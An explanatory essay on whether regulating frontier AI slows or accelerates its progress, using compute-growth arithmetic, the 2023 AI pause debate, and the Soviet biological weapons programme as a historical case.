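# Does regulating frontier AI slow its progress or speed it up?

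## How a rule could slow, speed up or redirect AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have begun to restrict these models through laws, executive orders, export controls (limits on selling a product or technology abroad) and commitments negotiated with companies. Regulation, in the broad sense, also includes treaties. Most of these rules aim to slow AI or steer it away from harm. Some critics argue that they can speed it up instead, because official attention may convince investors and rival states that AI is important, or because a shortage of one input may push researchers to find more efficient methods.

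Rules on frontier AI are only a few years old, so much of the evidence comes from older restrictions on biological weapons, battleships, gene-splicing and nuclear reactors. Interpreting that evidence requires some idea of what makes AI improve, because a rule changes the pace of progress only by changing one of the inputs that drive it.

### What drives progress

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI, which skilled people combine: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above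 which the European Union's AI Act applies stricter duties to models.

Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, meaning what a model can do, not how widely companies release it or people use it. At a commonly quoted rate of improvement in this algorithmic efficiency, a model that took 10,000 high-end chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

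Money matters mostly because it buys compute. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chips' performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. The growth in cost multiplied by the growth in performance per dollar is close to 5-fold, which suggests that most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. Anything that changes investors' willingness to fund AI therefore affects its progress fairly directly.

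Rules can target different inputs to AI development. Compute is the most common target because chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Above 10^25 FLOP, European law requires developers to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set reporting duties above 10^26 FLOP. Neither rule limits how much compute a company may use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a stricter regime in which states would prohibit training runs above a set size, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that raises general capabilities. The research restrictions would extend regulation to algorithms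 and talent.

Export controls can limit a foreign rival's access to compute, and data-protection law can restrict the data developers use. Rules on release affect a company's income, since it earns nothing from a model it cannot sell. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes the recent growth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power to their revenue and the funding that followed it.

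### Four effects

If a rule requires a developer to finish safety tests and file a report before selling a model, the developer will sell the model later and will pay engineers to write the report instead of improving the model. This is the *friction effect*, the slowing caused by a rule's costs, delays and prohibitions.

The *signal effect* speeds AI up. People learn from a rule that the technology is important, and extra money, talent or rivalry follows. For example, a finance minister who has never given AI much thought might read that a great power has banned the export of certain AI chips, and fund a national laboratory as a result.

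A company that cannot buy more chips may have its engineers find ways to train models with less compute. This shift in research toward methods that the rule does not restrict is the *redirection effect*. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), developers under a long-term compute limit might develop algorithms that make increasingly good use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Whether US chip controls had this effect on Chinese developers is a separate, empirical question.

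Finally, an expected rule can cause an *anticipation effect*, a rush to build, buy or release before the rule begins. If a government announces in January that chip sales will stop in June, buyers will stock up in May. Barnett warns that states expecting a global ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips to keep some capacity that nobody monitors.

Stockpiles of chips can also grow during a restriction. If a government caps the size of training runs for a year while factories keep shipping chips, the first run after the cap ends can be much larger than the last run before it began. This unused potential is called an *overhang*, and it means that a one-year pause may delay progress by much less than a year.

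### What counts as a signal

A rule can signal that AI is important only to someone who did not already know it. Suppose an investor puts the chance that AI will transform the economy at 20%, and thinks governments are four times as likely to pass a certain rule if it will than if it won't. Seeing the rule pass should raise that investor's estimate to 50%. An investor who started at 95% should move only to just under 99%, and will hardly change their portfolio as a result. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so few large investors or governments can still need a regulator to tell them that AI is important. They might learn something narrower from a rule, such as which type of chip officials consider decisive.

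Two other things look much like a signal in the investment figures. One is a subsidy that a government passes alongside a restriction. Sastry and colleagues list public investment in chip production, subsidised access to compute and export controls as separate tools, which a government can use independently. If a government subsidises its chip companies in the same year that it restricts chip exports, those companies grow because of the subsidy.

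A rule could also speed up AI by reducing uncertainty. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) reviews research on technology rules and concludes that unclear rules deter investment more consistently than regulation itself. A firm that cannot undo an investment has good reason to wait until it knows the law. The paper cites a study in which the first firm with a new kind of medical device waited about a third longer for US approval than later entrants, a gap that shrank when regulators issued clear guidance. Medical devices differ from AI, but a clear AI law can likewise attract investment even if nobody's opinion of the technology has changed.

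Who invests helps to show whether a rule affects investment by relieving uncertainty or by sending a signal. Relief from uncertainty should affect investment by the firms that the rule covers. A signal should also influence outsiders, including investors in countries where the rule has no force, even without a subsidy.

### The arithmetic of a delay

Researchers combine compute and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) gives the example of a new model that uses twice the compute of an old one, with algorithms that need half as much compute for the same performance, so effective compute has grown 4-fold. When compute grows by a factor *c* each year and efficiency by a factor *e*, a 100-fold gain in effective compute takes ln 100 / ln(*c* × *e*) years. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025),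 GPT-4 had roughly 100,000 to a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about four years earlier.

The growth rates below are illustrative.

| Scenario | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4× | 3× | 12× | 1.85 |
| Friction | 3× | 3× | 9× | 2.10 |
| Friction and redirection | 3× | 4× | 12× | 1.85 |
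| Signal | 5× | 3× | 15× | 1.70 |

A rule that cuts compute growth from 4-fold to 3-fold a year delays the 100-fold gain by about three months. If researchers respond by raising efficiency growth to 4-fold, the delay vanishes. If the rule instead attracts enough money to raise compute growth to 5-fold, the gain arrives about two months early. Neither shift is large, but each doubles for a 10,000-fold gain. A complete freeze on training compute would cause a much longer delay. With efficiency alone growing 3-fold a year, the 100-fold gain would take 4.2 years.

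### How fast the real rates are

Estimates of compute growth are similar. Heim and Koessler estimate that compute has grown about 4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI estimates 5-fold a year since 2020. Data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025, so the recent evidence is about companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4-fold a year through 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is now growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

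Estimates of efficiency growth are much less certain. The usual figure, about 3-fold a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 statistical study by Anson Ho and colleagues. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets the same number from the falling price of running openly available models, after removing the effect of falling hardware prices. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it in a real counterpart to the table's first row, multiplying growth factors of 1.5 and 2.5 for compute by 3 for algorithms to get about 11-fold a year.

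Other estimates are far from 3-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets 1.6-fold with data and model size held fixed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), direct comparisons between models give estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median near 10-fold, but its authors call the method "quite unreliable". One way of averaging in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 60-fold. Ho has since collected the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where the error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's best guess is now 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

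In the example, cutting compute growth from 4-fold to 3-fold a year causes a delay of over four months if efficiency doubles each year, five or six weeks if it grows 10-fold, and less than three weeks if it grows 50-fold.

Poor data is part of the trouble. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for anyone to follow one test over many years. Ho's 2024 study also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date, an assumption Ho now calls clearly false.

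A deeper problem is that efficiency may depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models, each with one component replaced by an older version, and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than 10-fold. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extrapolated that the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale). Both help mainly in large training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates from these results that the part of efficiency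 growth that does not depend on scale is only about 9% a year.

If that is right, the table understates friction. If all efficiency growth came from scaling up, cutting compute growth from 4-fold to 3-fold would also reduce efficiency growth to about 2.4-fold, and the delay would be nearly six months. A freeze would eventually stop progress. Ho gives the finding weight but doubts that it fully explains efficiency growth, because the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP while the conclusions extend to 10^23, and because capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute. Better training data would explain that improvement more easily. Current evidence doesn't show how far a limit on compute would also limit efficiency, and the case for redirection depends heavily on this.

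The rates may also be changing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. During the same weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for pacing, a deliberate slowing of capability gains without a halt to development. The plausible range for METR's estimate is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes. Outsiders can check little of the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI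 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's speed-up after allowing for the extra compute that the company probably gave its researchers for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45, so halving experiment compute would slow software progress by about 27%. A threshold on single training runs would not affect most of those experiments, so it could have quite a different effect from a limit on experiment compute.

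### What to ask of a past restriction

A rule may affect some developers' progress and not others'. An export control may slow the country it targets without affecting the country that imposed it, and a domestic rule may hold back local firms while a rival gains ground. Barnett expects a state that slows down alone to risk falling behind. The effect also depends on how progress is measured. The 60-fold estimate concerns how few resources later developers need to match a level that someone else has already reached. A restricted follower might keep benefiting from that kind of progress while the leaders slow down.

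A rule can delay a model's release without delaying development. If a regulator holds back a finished model for a month, customers wait, but the model is just as capable and its developer can use it to build the next one. Over a longer period, delayed releases can slow development too, by reducing the revenue that funds it. Investment, the direction of research and the pace of results can also change independently, so a surge of investment after a rule does not prove that the technology advanced faster.

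The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the rule. Regulations rarely change in isolation, as Vinals Musquera and Brennen point out, and their effects can take years to appear. AI's growth may also be about to slow for other reasons. The leading developers have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can no longer increase that share, Epoch AI calculates, 4-fold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A rule that took effect then would seem to have caused a slowdown that was coming anyway. Comparing the results with those of firms, countries or related technologies that the rule doesn't cover reduces the risk of this mistake. The comparison has to begin well before the rule's official date, because a rush to buy beforehand raises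 the starting point and makes the later fall look steeper than it was.

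## The arguments about frontier AI and who makes them

Most people who argue about slowing frontier AI agree that the technology could be dangerous, but they disagree about what would happen if governments tried to slow it. In 2023, forecasters and activists worried about AI risk held a debate about pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. One participant, David Manheim, came away thinking that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions and very little in their values.

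Some people expect restrictions on frontier AI to work because societies often restrict technologies. Others expect government attention to attract money and competitors, or expect limits on training to divert research and lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. A third group worries more about the period before any rules exist, when companies have a reason to hurry.

### Restraint is common

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects to the idea that technology follows a fixed path that nobody can leave or delay. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria were killing 500,000 people a year. Countries have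 barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, even though it might have made them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement to avoid it.

Grace also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. If work on such a valuable drug could be delayed for eleven years with nobody trying to stop it, a high potential payoff doesn't guarantee that a technology will arrive quickly.

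Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), gives reasons why restraint tends to last. Legislators face pressure to pass rules when something goes wrong, and have little to gain from repealing them. When a temporary ban comes up for renewal, the coalition that won it still exists, while the industry that opposed it probably has less money. Heninger has also surveyed technologies that countries held back for decades. He argues that a national rule can slow a whole field, because most invention happens in a few places and doesn't simply move abroad when one of those places declines.

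The opposing view is that the rewards of AI are too large for any rule to hold. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, published an essay titled "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, summarises it as "you can't beat them, so join them", and replies that societies can still choose which technologies to develop first. Grace quotes an older version of the objection from Steven Byrnes, that regulation would fail because voters, businesses and politicians all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. But governments heavily regulate medical research, which does both.

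More seriously, Grace's list leaves out the technologies that governments tried and failed to hold back, so it can't show how often restraint succeeds. Most of the examples also offered little military advantage, which may be why states gave them up so easily. Nuclear weapons did offer one, and participants in the 2023 debate drew opposite lessons from them. In Alexander's account, Gerald Monroe thought they showed an AI pause was impossible, since many countries had built them. Manheim replied that more countries would have built them without arms treaties.

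Monroe and Manheim agree about what happened but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) think this is typical, and that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about technological change. That seems right for the question of whether AI is more like a vaccine or a bomb. It is less convincing for the question of whether a particular rule delayed a particular result, because historians can investigate that by looking at places where the rule didn't apply.

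Some supporters of regulation also doubt that rules slow technology much. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and often help innovation, and that environmental standards gave rise to the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD instead of destroying the car industry. As Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules. The car example supports the narrower conclusion that rules can redirect innovation, because limits on exhaust fumes encouraged electric cars as a substitute for petrol ones. The equivalent for AI would be to shift effort from risky models to safer ones, which Grace counts as a way of slowing dangerous AI.

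Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk treat every force as either zero or infinite, so a rule that doesn't stop every dangerous project seems worthless to them. Most actual rules have an effect between those extremes. A three-month delay, as in the earlier example of slower compute growth, would matter to a company in a close race but might hardly matter to a government that needs ten years to prepare.

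### Attention as an accelerant

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses the term *attention hazard* for the risk created by drawing attention to an especially potent idea, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and a government that concentrates its defences on viruses shows that person where to look. Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons is a well-known example. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can increase the risk, because people infer that a secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

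Bostrom was mainly thinking of enemies looking for weapons. The argument applied to AI is that investors and governments also have many technologies they could support, and can learn from a rule which one to pick.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that officials and companies who describe AI as a race could increase the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They accepted that the description was partly accurate, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

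In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described how the argument about a race with China had changed. From the mid-2010s, companies used it mainly to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. From about 2023, it also served to justify state support in the form of subsidies, direct investment and export controls.

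Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI were urging it to spend more to counter China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

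This is fairly good evidence that talk of a race attracts money, though Pentagon spending might have risen anyway as the technology improved. It is much weaker evidence that rules attract money, because in most of these examples companies were using the race to argue against rules. Abiri notes that in 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the United States needed to beat China. This kind of attention can speed AI up without new funding, by removing obstacles.

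Export controls are the main exception, because the same people often want both restrictions and spending. In 2021 a US national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer. If spending rises after such a package, the controls may not be the cause.

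### Why officials fund or restrain

The attention argument also assumes that officials who notice AI will want more of it, but they might want less. Grace uses a simple game to help explain the difference. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, and a player who builds gives up one unit. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which each player loses ten units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other.

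Grace works through the case where *p* is 50%, in which each player should copy the other. The same payoffs can be used to calculate the value of each choice at any other probability. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p* and holding back is worth 0. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10.

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best choice |
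|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 45% to 90% | Build only if the rival builds |
| Above 90% | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact percentages mean little. But the game shows that learning how powerful AI is can lead an official to either policy. An official who thinks AI is powerful and fairly safe will fund it, while one who thinks it would almost certainly cause a disaster will restrain it. Between these views, the choice depends on what the official expects the rival to do, so claims about China's plans can have a large effect even if nobody's view of AI itself has changed.

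Those claims may be wrong. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention human-level AI, and that Chinese policymakers treat AI more like electricity than like a nuclear weapon. But a false belief about a rival can become true if acting on it changes how the rival behaves. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new US AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. That is only one person's remark, but it illustrates how this can happen.

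Ordinary voters seem to lean towards restraint. Philip Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of US adults preferred safe development to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Fox adds that few of them care enough to put the issue on the political agenda. The lobby for funding is much more active, so when public concern is low, official attention is more likely to lead to funding than to restraint.

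### What a rule can still reveal

Heninger makes almost the opposite claim, that investors and foreign governments take a ban as a sign that a technology will not be the next big thing. He argues that venture capital leaves quickly and talent follows more slowly, as students choose other careers. When the ban ends, the money might come back soon, but the people would take longer.

Both claims could be right, but about different rules. The attention argument is more plausible for export controls than for safety rules. An export control shows investors that the government considers a product valuable enough to keep from a rival, whereas a rule that forbids the government's own companies to sell the product shows them that it may never earn anything.

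This argument is also more plausible for an obscure technology. Bostrom is right that a public idea can become more prominent, but AI has little prominence left to gain. A new rule can still reveal more specific information. For example, a sudden restriction on one model might suggest that government testers had found something alarming. An export control also shows foreign buyers that their supplier may cut them off, which gives a government a reason to invest at home even if it learns nothing new about AI.

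These motives are hard to tell apart, as European spending shows. By early 2025 the European Commission had announced a €20 billion plan for data centres with 100,000 AI chips each, and President Macron had announced about €110 billion in investment pledges for France, according to the AI Now Institute. Both announcements came more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so they more likely reflect fear of depending on US companies than a new belief in AI's importance. The chipmaker Nvidia was also encouraging countries to build "sovereign AI" with their own infrastructure, partly to find new customers.

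### Limits that divert research and store up a jump

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, expected companies to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. For example, they might build models with fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and use them more efficiently. Belrose also expected some developers to train models illegally on computers abroad, and governments outside the pause to invest more in the hope of getting ahead.

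Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) worried that a pause would be hard to end. In Alexander's summary, he pointed to supposedly temporary restrictions that became permanent, such as the ban on nuclear tests above ground. He thought a long pause would either collapse and release a large overhang or need increasingly harsh international enforcement. His worry that a pause would be hard to end is close to Heninger's view that restraint lasts, but Matthew Barnett sees it as a reason not to start.

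Enforcing a ban would get harder over time because training gets cheaper. If a ban made chips ten times as expensive, the 1.5-fold annual improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports would offset the increase in under six years. If algorithmic efficiency also kept growing 3-fold a year, offsetting the increase would take about a year and a half.

Belrose and Matthew Barnett both feared that a pause would end in an abrupt jump in capabilities, which would give researchers less chance to find and fix problems in weaker models first. Alexander's account suggests that this objection applies to some kinds of pause much more than others, and most of all to a fixed six-month pause, which nobody in the debate defended. Companies might need six months to prepare their next large training run anyway, and hardware would keep improving during the pause. A "surgical" pause would start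 just before AI became dangerous and last slightly less than the leading developer's head start over its rivals, but people may not know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the head start is.

A "regulatory" pause would last until a licensing agency was ready to check new models. Alexander expects such an agency to be overcautious and to slow progress by orders of magnitude or stop it completely. He bases this on how US regulators have handled nuclear power, drugs and San Francisco housing. In that case, companies could not start using all their saved-up chips at once.

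#### Has it happened before?

Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies, meaning cases where a steady trend stopped for some outside reason, such as a war or a law, and then grew unusually fast until it returned to its old path. He searched several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries on the cost and output of technologies and from 21 case studies of technical progress.

The closest match was the land speed record, which rose little between 1939 and 1963. Jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime, then raised it very quickly for two years, but it did not quite return to the earlier trend before another pause. Optical cables fit the shape better, but their pause came from a difficult technical problem, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a policy.

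Besides the persistence of regulation and the loss of hype, Heninger suggests that a pause would slow progress in advanced chips. Jet engines kept improving regardless of demand from fast cars, which are a tiny part of the market. AI companies, by contrast, are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so chipmakers would have less money for research if those companies stopped buying.

Readers of the review on LessWrong proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample, since the US fleet grew enormously after they lapsed. Heninger looked into it and found no tonnage data he trusted to within a factor of two. He also thought a navy's size mostly reflected the threat of war. Another reader, commenting at AI Impacts, argued that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper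 during a pause.

Heninger's search is a reason not to assume that an overhang is normal. It can't rule one out for AI, because governments have rarely banned a technology for a fixed time and then lifted the ban completely, so there may have been few opportunities for an overhang to appear.

#### Which inputs keep growing

The size of an overhang depends on what continues during the pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a sharp jump after a pause is unlikely because the pause would restrict many of the bottlenecks on AI progress at once. A commenter on the essay replied that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs, and that chips and efficiency would keep improving, with some of the efficiency gains coming from hobbyists who try to run models on their own computers. The commenter estimated that a given sum of money would buy 64 times as much compute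 after three years.

That figure implies a four-fold gain every year. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.5-fold a year, the gain over three years would be only about 3.4-fold. The total stock of chips could grow much faster if companies kept buying them, but a company that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy more unless it needed them to serve customers.

Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, the rates used earlier. Suppose also that a government freezes the size of training runs for a year, after which they grow at their old rate again.

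| During the one-year cap | Growth in available compute | Growth in efficiency | Jump when the cap ends | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs stop | none | none | none | 12 months late |
| Both inputs slow down | 2× | 1.5× | 3× | 7 months late |
| Only efficiency stops | 4× | none | 4× | 5 months late |
| Both inputs continue | 4× | 3× | 12× | no delay |
| Efficiency speeds up | 4× | 4× | 16× | 1 month early |

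An overhang can cancel a delay, but it can't by itself make AI arrive sooner. That would happen only if the cap led researchers to find efficiency improvements they wouldn't otherwise have found, while the supply of chips kept growing almost as fast as before. The best-known application of this argument is the claim that US chip controls made Chinese models more efficient.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, are less optimistic about what researchers can do without more compute. They study METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, because researchers use compute to find better algorithms. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth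 in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. A slowdown in compute would then slow algorithmic progress too, as in the second row of the table.

Their model rules out AI that improves its own software indefinitely without more chips, so anyone who expects that kind of self-improvement has reason to doubt the result. The result also concerns a general slowdown in compute, not a cap on individual training runs. Such a cap would leave developers free to spend their chips on smaller experiments.

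### Rushing before the rules arrive

Fox, who works at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, argues that a lack of scrutiny also speeds AI up. In March 2025 he thought that the public was paying little attention to AI, and that a major accident, job losses or something unpredictable would probably change this within one to three years. Companies can foresee this too, so they have a reason to create "facts on the ground" while few people are watching, to be in a stronger position when the public starts to demand rules.

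Fox describes three kinds of dependence that companies could create. If many industries rely on AI, its developers may become too big to fail, as some banks did before the financial crisis. If armed forces and power grids use AI, governments will hesitate to restrict the companies that supply it. And if AI systems take over much of AI research, progress may become too fast for governments to stop. Fox thinks competition and the wish to survive as a company would be enough to cause this, even without bad intentions.

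Harvard's Ash Center describes similar behaviour in other industries. Companies and investors often build a new technology into existing systems before it is ready, to "save a spot" for it later. The more widely they do this, the harder the technology becomes to remove, even if it works badly.

The difficulty with Fox's argument is that AI companies have many other reasons to hurry. He mentions several, including competition for investment and market share, governments' desire to stay ahead of their adversaries, and researchers' urge to build whatever they can. He argues that low scrutiny is a further, neglected reason, but doesn't estimate how much it speeds companies up. A company that expected no regulation might release its products just as fast.

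Selling AI to banks and armies also spreads its use without directly improving its capabilities, as the automation of research would.

If Fox is even partly right, companies that face no rule yet may already be moving faster because they expect one eventually, so their pace isn't a neutral baseline. A law that took effect without much warning would remove some of that incentive, whereas one that parliament announced years in advance might strengthen it. The timing of AI rules would then matter as much as their content. Even Amodei's case for pacing might cause a short-term rush if rivals took it as a sign that binding limits were coming.

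### Telling the arguments apart

The four arguments overlap, but each makes at least one prediction that the others don't.

| Argument | Distinctive prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint is common | Results come later than in similar fields without the rule, and the lag outlasts the rule | The restricted field keeps up with the others |
| Attention accelerates | New money comes from people whom the rule does not affect, especially if the technology was obscure | Only people who lost access to something invest more |
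| Limits store up a jump | Research moves to whatever the rule leaves free, and progress exceeds its old rate when the rule ends | Growth resumes at the old rate or more slowly |
| Low scrutiny causes rushing | Companies hurry before the rule begins, mainly those that expect it to cover them | Companies that expect no rule hurry just as much |

A rise in investment after an export control is especially easy to misread. A country that loses access to foreign chips and then pays for its own chip factories may simply be replacing what it lost. New spending by a third country that can still buy the chips would be better evidence for the attention argument, but even that country's government may be spending only because it fears being cut off next.

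The stored-up jump can only appear if a rule ends. The naval treaties and the 1974 moratorium on gene-splicing did end, although stricter guidelines replaced the moratorium. Nuclear safety rules have mostly stayed in place, so the nuclear industry offers evidence on whether restrictions slow or redirect research, but not on what would happen if they ended.

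## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or keeping weapons that spread disease. The Soviet Union signed it and in 1973 created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network at the centre of the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme is probably the best-known case of a technology expanding after a ban, although the Soviet leadership had approved the expansion before it signed the treaty.

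### From renunciation to expansion

President Nixon announced the end of the US offensive programme on 25 November 1969. Britain had already secretly given up its own weapons, and in July 1969 it proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971. US and Soviet negotiators then agreed the final text, which dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection, according to Leitenberg's 2014 statement to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

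The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928 but was making little progress by the late 1960s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) suggests two reasons. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons were far more useful, and Soviet genetics had not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed on biologists. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked for Biopreparat, recalled that the military command had considered closing the programme.

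| Date | Restriction | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | None on possession | Progress stalls |
| November 1969 | The US renounces biological weapons | |
| 1970 or early 1971 | | Scientists lobby for expansion |
| 1971 | The Soviet Union accepts the idea of a treaty | The leadership approves a huge expansion by the end of the year |
| April 1972 | The treaty opens for signature | |
| 1973 | | A decree creates Biopreparat |
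| March 1975 | The treaty takes effect | The expansion continues in breach of it |

Leitenberg dates the approval to the very end of 1971, while Zilinskas dates it to between 1969 and 1971. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, dates the decree that created Biopreparat to 1973.

Russian military archives remain closed, so historians measure the programme mainly by its staff and sites. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), the most detailed history, puts the number of scientists, engineers and support staff at 65,000. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, run by Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. At least seven or eight of them were factories that could start making weapons if the government expected a major war. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science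 and Technology, gives a similar total of five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and plants.

The results were less impressive than the investment. By 1990 Soviet scientists had developed and tested weapons based on the new genetics, but the stockpile still contained only older types.

### Why the programme grew

Zilinskas gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body. Ovchinnikov saw that Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and probably concluded that the leadership would pay to catch up only if it expected weapons in return. He supposedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Former colleagues said that weapons did not interest him. His main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against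 officers who wanted to close it.

Carus's (2014) review also describes biologists using military interest to obtain money. But the evidence comes largely from interviews with scientists, who would have seen more of Ovchinnikov's role than of the generals' and lacked the security clearance to know how the leadership reached its decision. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who described Ovchinnikov's memo to the Central Committee, had only heard about it from friends.

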